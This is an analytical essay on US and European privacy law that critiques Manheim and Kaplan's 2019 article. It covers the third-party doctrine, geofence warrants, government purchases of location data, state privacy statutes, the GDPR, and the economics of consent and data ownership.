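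Most federal appeals courts have gone further than the Supreme Court by recognising some right against government disclosure of personal information, which they weigh against the government's reasons for disclosing it. The Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio, recognises the right only when the disclosure endangers some other fundamental right. It sided with undercover police officers after the city of Columbus gave their personnel files to lawyers for members of a gang they had investigated, because the release put the officers' lives at risk. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., has expressed "grave doubts" that the right exists at all. In 2019, after hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office, it held that the right, if it exists, doesn't cover a failure to guard data against thieves.

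So a person whose data the government mishandles has a claim in many courts, but it is a narrow one.

### Decisional privacy after *Roe*

For decisional privacy, Manheim and Kaplan cite *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), which protected married couples' use of contraceptives, and *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which protected abortion. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), but the majority said it was not casting doubt on *Griswold*. The majority also criticised *Roe* for confusing the right to shield information with the right to make personal decisions, so *Dobbs* didn't directly affect informational privacy.

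*Dobbs* may have indirectly weakened the constitutional case for informational privacy. The majority asked whether an unwritten right is deeply rooted in the nation's history, and a right to control what goes into a database would have trouble passing that test. Losing the decisional right to abortion has also made informational privacy matter more, because in a state that bans abortion, a search for pills or location data showing a visit to a clinic can become evidence in a criminal investigation.

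The loss of *Roe* does nothing to Manheim and Kaplan's complaint about advertisers, though, because neither *Roe* nor *Griswold* ever applied to an advertiser.

### Why companies fall outside the Constitution

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts the states, and the Bill of Rights restricts the government. Constitutional rights therefore generally do not bind private companies, a rule courts call the state action doctrine.

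If the Supreme Court declared informational privacy a fundamental right, a patient could sue a state hospital that published her diagnosis. But she still couldn't use the Constitution against a data broker that guessed it from her shopping and sold the guess.

Courts treat a company as the government when it does something that traditionally only governments did, such as running an entire town, or when officials direct its conduct. But they read these exceptions narrowly. In 2020, for example, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that YouTube had become a public forum and therefore had to respect its users' free speech rights.

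Manheim and Kaplan raise the state action doctrine when discussing equality, where they complain that private control of communications moves rights from citizens to corporate directors. They later call for an "override" of the doctrine for privacy violations. Taken literally, that would be a bad idea, because a church would owe its members freedom of religion and a newspaper couldn't reject a letter because of its opinions. But in a footnote they concede that Congress would struggle to extend the Constitution to private parties, and suggest that it create parallel rights by statute, as it did in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This proposal is more sensible and requires no change to the doctrine.

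### The third-party doctrine

The Constitution offers more protection when the government wants the data. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police normally need a warrant to conduct a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a search has included any intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in whatever they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to cheques and deposit slips held by a bank in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and extended it to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Smith*, a robbery victim had been getting threatening calls, and the police asked the phone company, without a warrant, to record the numbers a suspect dialled from home. The Court held that they didn't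 need a warrant, because the suspect had conveyed the numbers to the phone company by dialling them.

Manheim and Kaplan observe that some company now holds almost every fact about a person. They list travel histories at Google Maps and Waze, financial records at banks, and medical records at doctors' offices and insurers, and conclude that the government may get them unless a statute or another legal duty prevents it. Congress responded to both rulings, with a 1978 law on bank records and a 1986 law on recording dialled numbers, though both laws require less than a full warrant. These laws support Manheim and Kaplan's remark that Congress can modify the doctrine without waiting for the Court.

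### From *Jones* to *Carpenter*

Manheim and Kaplan see one hopeful sign in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Manheim and Kaplan write that a majority of the Court supported a "mosaic theory", under which many observations can together amount to a search because they reveal what no single one would.

Manheim and Kaplan have counted the votes correctly. Alito and three other justices thought such long tracking was a search, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed on that point, which makes five. But she also joined Scalia's majority opinion, which based the decision on the police's physical trespass on the car. Only her own opinion looks much like the mosaic theory, since she worried about what the collected trips would reveal. Alito relied more on what people expect of the police, who rarely had the resources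 to follow anyone for a month.

A five-justice majority adopted this view in *Carpenter v. United States* on 22 June 2018. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records from wireless carriers with court orders that required less evidence than a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of such records is a search. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records reveal so much and because nobody can take part in modern life without a phone that creates them. It left *Smith* and *Miller* in place and didn't decide whether police could get less than seven days of records without a warrant.

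Manheim and Kaplan never mention *Carpenter*, though their 2019 article cites news from April of that year, ten months after the decision. This is the most serious legal omission in the privacy half of the article. Readers would conclude that the Fourth Amendment never protects location records held by a company, when the Court had just ruled that it sometimes does.

### Two hours of location data

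The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which involved one of the companies on their list. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed only that he seemed to be talking on a phone. The police got a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to report which phones were in a certain area at a certain time.

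The police sent the warrant to Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google gave them records, without names, of 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of these users, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, wherever they had gone. The police then chose three and got their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

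On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little for the Fourth Amendment to protect. Kagan answered that a single trip can be private, such as one to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. The nine users' records had shown visits to homes, a school and a hospital. She also pointed out that the Fourth Amendment has never required a minimum amount of information; the recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes. Because the police chose the two hours from a database of everywhere the phone had been, the short extract did little to limit their power.

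That last argument is close to Manheim and Kaplan's worry that profiles are dangerous because of what the holder could look up. It also makes the mosaic theory unnecessary for phone location, because the Fourth Amendment applies even when the police haven't collected many pieces of data.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. It argued that carrying a phone may be unavoidable, but users choose to turn on Location History, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. She said Google didn't tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location or that the police might get the records. She added that almost everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email, and concluded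 that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Gorsuch would drop the question of expectations and ask whether the data was Chatrie's property. He thought it was, since Google's terms called it the user's information and let him edit, export or delete it. His approach fits well with Manheim and Kaplan's proposal that people should own their personal data. But a company might be able to remove the protection by rewriting its terms, a weakness they don't discuss.

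In dissent, Alito saw no difference between Google and the bank in *Miller*. In his view, Chatrie had let a company record his movements in return for a service, and took the risk that it would share them. He thought the majority had discarded every limit that made *Carpenter* narrow: a week or more of data, a full picture of someone's life, and no real choice about creating the data. Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed movements that were public anyway. Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent that said the Court shouldn't have taken the case.

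That part is somewhat persuasive. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Chatrie may not benefit either. The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and had sufficient grounds at each of its three steps. Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled that the last two steps failed, because the police chose whom to examine without returning to a judge. Even if the appeals court agrees, it may let prosecutors use the evidence if it finds that the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

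### How much of the doctrine is left?

Manheim and Kaplan wanted the third-party doctrine overridden. The U.S. Supreme Court has now done that for phone location data, but the position is much less clear for other data.

| Data a company holds | Does the Fourth Amendment require a warrant? |
|---|---|
| Phone location records | Yes, except in emergencies and similar cases |
| Emails, photos, calendars | Probably; Kagan describes them as the user's own, but the case wasn't about them |
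| Bank records | No, under *Miller* |
| Numbers dialled on a landline | No, under *Smith* |
| Purchases, web searches, payment app records | Unsettled; Alito thinks the third-party doctrine still covers them |
| Conversations with a chatbot | Unsettled |
| A company's inferences about a person | Unsettled |

Bank records are the hardest to reconcile with the rest. As Alito notes, card payments can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or donated to a church, just as a phone's location can. If location is protected because it reveals so much, *Miller* looks like a rule suited to a time when people mostly paid in cash.

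Chatbot conversations have a good claim to protection under Kagan's reasoning. They are at least as revealing as a list of the places someone has been, people treat them rather like a diary, and chatbots are now an ordinary part of using a phone. Inferences are a harder case. A guess that someone is pregnant may be more sensitive than any of the purchases behind it, but the company made the guess, and the person may never have seen it. It is therefore difficult to say that the guess belongs to the person, and Kagan's argument depended partly on such ownership, while Gorsuch's depended on it entirely.

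### Buying the data instead

In *Chatrie*, the police forced a company to hand over its records. A government agency can also buy data. When an app auctions its ad space, the details it sends to bidders can include the phone's location, and companies that receive those details can keep and resell them.

On 18 March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. According to Mackey's *Kash Patel Admits Under Oath FBI Is Buying Location Data on Americans*, Wyden first reminded Patel of his predecessor Christopher Wray's 2023 testimony. Wray had said that the bureau had bought location data derived from internet advertising in the past but was no longer doing so. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools" and does "purchase commercially available information" in ways consistent with the Constitution and federal law (FedScoop,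 2026).

Mackey and The Washington Times (2026) treat this as an admission that the FBI buys location data, though Patel didn't say so. MediaPost's *Sen. Wyden Calls For Law Prohibiting Feds From Buying Consumer Data* more carefully attributes that reading to Wyden. The reading is reasonable because Patel was answering a question about location data and gave no commitment. Eight days earlier, Wyden (2026) had complained in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights* that the nominee to lead the National Security Agency wouldn't commit to the agency's past policy of not buying such data.

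The justices didn't address in *Chatrie* whether police conduct a search when they buy location data, and Kagan's wording can support either answer. In one place she writes that the police conduct a search when they "acquire" the data, which would include buying it. In another she writes that they intrude when they "demand" it, which a buyer doesn't do.

Those who say that buying data isn't a search argue that the Fourth Amendment doesn't normally stop the police from accepting what a private party freely offers. Ban the Cams' *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (2026) summarises a version of this argument from Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee and says the FBI should use data that is commercially available. Wyden calls buying it without a warrant an end run around the Fourth Amendment.

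Wyden has the better argument for phone location. Cotton's point works only if being for sale makes information public, and the phone's owner usually had no part in the sale. Someone who lets a weather app see their location has not "truly shared" it with a broker, to use the test from *Carpenter*. A location record also reveals the same things whether the FBI bought it or compelled a company to produce it. But this is a prediction about how courts should extend *Chatrie*, and a judge who cares most about compulsion could rule the other way.

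Wyden also said that buying data is particularly dangerous now that AI can comb through huge amounts of it (quoted in Briefly's *Patel dodges question about FBI buying location data*). Alito's opinion in *Jones* helps explain why. People used to be safe from constant tracking largely because it cost too much. Buying records removes most of the cost of collecting them, and AI removes much of the cost of reading them. Advertising data usually labels a phone with a code instead of a name, but software can look up who lives at the address where the phone is kept overnight. The reports of the hearing don't describe what software the FBI uses, so this is a warning about what the FBI could do. Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, similarly argues that the risk of abuse, once theoretical, now feels more immediate, and wants lawmakers to act.

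In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219–199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. By March 2026 Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, had introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require federal agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' personal information, and the House had a similar bill. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by state and local agencies.

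## Why do privacy statutes and consent leave gaps, and would the authors' proposals close them?

Because the Constitution rarely binds companies, someone who objects to a company's profile of them has to rely on lawsuits for damages, on statutes, or on the terms they agreed to. Manheim and Kaplan think all three fail, and they were mostly right in 2019. Many states have passed privacy laws since then, but most still leave people to protect their own privacy. Several of the reforms Manheim and Kaplan propose have the same weakness.

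### Why the privacy torts miss profiling

William Prosser's four privacy torts, the wrongs a victim can sue over, each require an element that profiling usually lacks. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), Illinois cardholders sued the company for sorting them by spending, under labels such as "Rodeo Drive Chic", and renting lists of their names to merchants. The court rejected the intrusion claim because cardholders had voluntarily given the company the information by using their cards. It rejected the appropriation claim because a single name had little value until the company put it on a list.

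The other two torts require publicity. A broker that sells a diagnosis to one insurer hasn't told the public, and neither has a company that keeps a false guess in its own database. Courts sometimes stretch the tort of intrusion. In 2020 a federal appeals court let Facebook users sue over cookies that tracked them across the web after they logged out. But that case was about secret collection, which fits the tort more easily than inference does.

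Even a statutory right to sue may not help. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could seek damages. The other 6,332 could not, because an error that no outsider had seen hadn't caused them concrete harm.

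### One pregnancy, three sets of rules

American privacy statutes mostly regulate particular industries, an approach Manheim and Kaplan call sectoral. Suppose a woman is pregnant. Her doctor knows from a test, her period-tracking app has a record because she entered it, and a shop has guessed from her purchases.

| Who holds the fact | Main federal law | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | HIPAA, the 1996 health insurance law, and its privacy rules | Her written permission for most uses beyond treatment, payment and running the practice |
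| App | Federal Trade Commission Act; Health Breach Notification Rule | Keeping its promises, and telling her if it shares her health data without permission |
| Shop | Federal Trade Commission Act | No permission, but no deceptive or unfair conduct |

The doctor has the strictest duties, but HIPAA has exceptions, including one for court orders, and patients can't sue under it. HIPAA generally doesn't cover the app, because it isn't a healthcare provider or insurer and doesn't work for one. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the app Flo of telling Facebook and Google which users were pregnant after promising to keep such data private. Flo settled without paying a fine. In August 2025 a jury found Meta liable under a 1967 California eavesdropping law for collecting Flo users' data.

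A shop has the most freedom when it infers private facts about its own customers. The journalist Charles Duhigg reported in 2012 that Target estimated how likely shoppers were to be pregnant from their purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion. No federal privacy statute required Target to ask them first. Selling such inferences is legally riskier. In December 2024 the FTC accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling inferences about people's health, religion and politics, which it had drawn from the locations of their phones. Gravy settled, so no court has decided whether selling such inferences is unfair.

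Manheim and Kaplan blame these gaps partly on Congress, which they say passed its last major privacy law, covering electronic communications, in 1986. But their own list of important statutes includes later laws, such as HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which makes banks explain how they share customers' financial data and let customers opt out of some sharing. Congress also passed a children's online privacy law in 1998. A more accurate criticism is that Congress has never passed a general law on what companies may do with personal data.

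### Agreeing without reading

Where no statute applies, a company's terms usually determine what it may do with personal data. Manheim and Kaplan point out that users can't negotiate these terms and hardly anyone reads them. Citing *The Atlantic*, they say it would take 76 eight-hour days to read all the privacy policies a person typically encounters.

The study behind that figure, by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor (2008), estimated roughly 200 to 250 hours a year, which is 25 to 31 working days. The magazine seems to have mistaken 25 working days for 25 24-hour days, then converted them into working days again. The argument still holds with the lower figure, because nobody will spend five weeks a year reading privacy policies.

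Manheim and Kaplan also cite two surveys. In IBM's, 78% of American consumers said a company's ability to keep data private was extremely important, but only 20% completely trusted companies to protect it. In one by the marketing agency Blue Fountain Media, 90% were very concerned about online privacy, but 60% happily downloaded apps without reading the terms. Manheim and Kaplan conclude that people care but feel powerless, though a sceptic could equally conclude that people care less than they tell pollsters.

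Joseph Turow and colleagues (2015) provide better evidence in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*. Of 1,506 American adults, 58% said both that they wanted control over what marketers learn about them and that they had come to accept having little, which looks more like resignation than indifference.

The FTC published non-binding principles for behavioural advertising in 2009, including consent before using sensitive data. It can sue a company for deceiving people, but it is hard to accuse a company of breaking its promises if it promised very little. Trade associations have their own codes, but Manheim and Kaplan say the only penalty for ignoring them is losing membership.

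### What the states have done since

Manheim and Kaplan described one general state privacy law, California's, before it took effect. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a press release from a technology trade association, counts 23 states with such laws, including four that passed them in 2026. The association complains that differences between the laws raise costs, but Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, finds that the laws have more in common than not.

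Nearly all of the state privacy laws let companies decide what to collect as long as they give notice. Residents can see and delete their data, and in most of these states they can opt out of targeted ads, sales of their data and some profiling. Many of the laws require companies to get consent for sensitive data. Most don't let individuals sue, which leaves enforcement to the state.

An opt-out is only useful if companies honour it. Senator Ron Wyden has asked several state regulators to pursue companies that selectively ignore requests to stop selling data, according to Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion*. Global Privacy Control, a browser signal, saves people from repeating the request hundreds of times by sending every site a request not to sell or share their data. California requires companies to honour the signal, a legal requirement that Do Not Track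 lacked.

California has also built a tool called DROP for deleting information held by data brokers, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recommends it. One request goes to every broker registered with the state, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. DROP doesn't cover data that a company collected directly from its own customers, so the shop could keep its pregnancy score.

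State laws increasingly cover such guesses, though. Manheim and Kaplan correctly noted that California's law treats inferences as personal information. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that companies must disclose the inferences they hold to consumers who ask, including inferences the companies generated themselves. But the right to delete applies to data collected "from" the consumer, which arguably excludes a company's own guesses. Washington's 2023 health privacy law goes further and covers health information inferred from other data, so a shop there needs consent to create a pregnancy score unless the customer asked for something that requires the score.

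Delaware will treat inferences used to reveal sensitive traits as sensitive data from January 2027, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Large users of profiling there will also have to assess its impact when they use it in important automated decisions. Vermont's law, which covers AI, profiling and health data, takes effect in 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Vermont Privacy Law Raises Compliance Bar, Starting in 2028* (2026).

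From January 2027, California will regulate companies that use software in place of human judgement to decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, education or health care. These companies will have to tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Advertising doesn't count as such a decision, so the rules won't cover it, although it takes up most of Manheim and Kaplan's discussion of autonomy.

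### Congress keeps failing

*Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) describes three recent attempts at a general federal law. The first, in 2022, would have limited how much data companies could collect. A House committee approved it 53–2, contrary to Quinlan's statement that it never got out of committee, but the full House never voted on it. A bipartisan attempt in 2024 also failed. Both lost support from lawmakers in states such as California because they would have overridden many state laws.

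House Republicans introduced the third, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) explains that the bill would let people opt out of targeted ads and data sales, and would require consent for sensitive data. It would also override state laws on the same subjects. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, said this would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and end California's system for deleting personal data from brokers in one step.

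The bill would limit companies to the data they reasonably need for the purposes they have disclosed. This limit is weak because a company that wants more data can disclose more purposes. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that few consumers read those disclosures and none can change them. Representative Cliff Bentz, a Republican, said he often scrolls quickly through such policies and automatically clicks "yes".

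A national law would help people in the 27 states that have no general privacy law, but the current version of this bill would take stronger rights away from tens of millions of others. In September, experts told Quinlan that Congress was very unlikely to pass any such bill in 2026. A separate draft would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That might affect state rules on automated decisions.

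### What Europe does differently

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost every industry, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, so Manheim and Kaplan oversimplify when they summarise it as an "opt-in" system. Another ground is the company's "legitimate interests", which allows it to use data without asking, though people can object afterwards. In 2023 the EU's highest court rejected most of Facebook's other justifications for personalised advertising, which left consent as the main one.

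The GDPR also requires companies to collect data for a specific purpose and bars them from reusing it for an incompatible one without a new justification, such as consent. Manheim and Kaplan rightly see that this is awkward for companies that gather data first and look for uses later. The rule addresses over-collection more directly than anything in most state laws.

Sensitive inferences get strong protection too. In 2022 the same court ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner counted as using sensitive data, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, a European shop would generally need explicit consent to give a customer a pregnancy score.

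People have a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In 2023 the court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so a company can't always escape the rule by having an employee approve the software's recommendation. The right doesn't cover most targeted ads because their effects aren't serious enough.

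Manheim and Kaplan wrongly say that European law bars companies from sharing personal data across borders without the person's express consent. They cite a news story from 2006, ten years before the EU adopted the GDPR. Data moves freely within the EU. It can also leave if the European Commission has approved the destination's protections or if the sender and recipient sign standard contracts with safeguards, with consent as a fallback when neither applies.

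Europe is now considering looser rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package it pitched as saving €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, but the Council, which represents the member states, rejected that change. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early Council draft that also dropped changes to the rule on automated decisions. By May the Council's draft had removed three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

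The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and makes AI training easier. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that it weakens data protection and releases personal data for AI training. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

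### The proposals

Manheim and Kaplan call their reforms a "wish list". Governments have enacted some version of most of them.

| Proposal | Where something similar is law |
|---|---|
| Make informational privacy a fundamental right | The EU; California, whose constitutional right to privacy also binds companies |
| Require privacy by design | The EU |
| Require opt-in consent | The EU, for most tracking cookies and much sensitive data; many US states, for sensitive data |
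| Disclose downstream uses of data | The EU; Delaware from 2027, where people can ask which third parties received their data |
| Impose liability for collecting data without consent | The EU; Illinois, for biometric data such as face scans |
| Let people own their data | Nowhere in full |
| Require outside audits | The EU, for very large online platforms; New York City, for hiring software |
| Require human supervision of automated decisions | The EU, for decisions with serious effects |

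Data ownership fits poorly with the other proposals. Manheim and Kaplan say the GDPR amounts to ownership because it gives people control. But an owner can sell property permanently, while a European who agrees to tracking can later withdraw consent. They also want to promote blockchain, a shared record designed to be very hard to alter, so that people can track and sell their data. Such a record would be hard to reconcile with a right to delete that data.

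### Can people protect themselves?

Solove's *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* argues that laws that rely on individual control require too much of people. A shopper who lets a supermarket record her purchases can't know what other data the supermarket will later combine with that record, or what a future program will infer from it. Better disclosures won't fix this, because the supermarket may not know either.

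The economist Maximilian Kasy raises a different problem in *The Means of Prediction* (2025), which is that other people's data can reveal things about you. DNA is the clearest case, since relatives share it. In the earlier broker example, 5,000 people disclosed an illness, and their answers let the broker guess who else had it. The broker still needed data about each of the others, but only ordinary data that most would have seen no reason to withhold.

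This also undermines ownership, as Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2022) show in *Too Much Data*. To illustrate their idea, suppose each of two sisters would lose $10 worth of privacy if a company learned a certain trait of hers exactly, and less if it only got a better guess. If the correlation between their traits is 0.8, then in a simple statistical model, learning one sister's trait removes 0.8² = 64% of the uncertainty about the other's.

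If Ana expects Beth to sell, she expects to lose $6.40 of privacy even if she keeps her own data, and only $3.60 more if she sells it. Beth can reason the same way about Ana, so the company can buy both sets of data for just over $7.20 in total, although the sisters together lose $20 of privacy. If the data is worth $15 to the company, the sale goes ahead and leaves the three of them $5 worse off overall, even though each sister owned her data and made a sensible choice.

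Hartzog adds that people will get used to whatever companies do. This matters legally because many privacy rules depend on what people reasonably expect. Manheim and Kaplan say, for example, that companies under the GDPR must consider how people expect their data to be used. If people come to expect tracking everywhere, such rules protect them less. Asking for consent many times a day may speed this up by getting people used to agreeing automatically.

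### What do stricter rules cost?

Manheim and Kaplan say little about the economic drawbacks of their proposals, but economists have studied the GDPR closely. Jian Jia and colleagues (2021) found that the number of venture capital deals for EU technology firms fell by about 26% relative to the United States soon after the GDPR took effect. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the rate of new launches halved.

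Some of those apps may have depended on the data practices the law was meant to stop, but the fall in launches is harder to dismiss. But Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that the GDPR led European firms to store about 26% less data than comparable American firms, so the law did reduce the over-collection that Manheim and Kaplan criticize.

The effect on competition should worry them more, because they also want to limit the power of large technology companies. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after enforcement began. Websites mostly kept the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

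In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon replies that good regulation helps businesses compete, because people invest and trade more in markets they trust. That is plausible over the long run, but these studies mostly measured the first few years, so they can't confirm it or rule it out. They do suggest that strict privacy rules need strong competition policy alongside them.

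### Does opt-in work if nobody reads the terms?

The best argument for requiring opt-in consent, even if nobody reads the terms, is that it changes what happens when people do nothing. An opt-in rule stops a company from using the data of everyone who ignores the question, which an opt-out rule would allow.

Apple tested this in 2021, when it made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The request is a short question with two buttons, which users can answer without reading a privacy policy. Estimates of how many refuse vary, but most are above half. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022.

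But requests for consent have to be fair. Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) checked British websites that used popular consent pop-ups and found that only about 12% met minimal European requirements. In their experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Companies can also charge people who refuse, as Meta began doing in 2023 to Europeans who didn't want personalised ads. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for not offering a proper free alternative.

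The same reply doesn't work for ownership. The company writes the terms, and an owner who never reads them won't notice a clause that transfers the data. Unless the law restricted such clauses, companies would soon own most of the data again. Manheim and Kaplan's proposals for privacy by design and outside audits are more promising because they don't depend on the user's attention. Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data goes further, since it applies even when the customer has clicked "yes".
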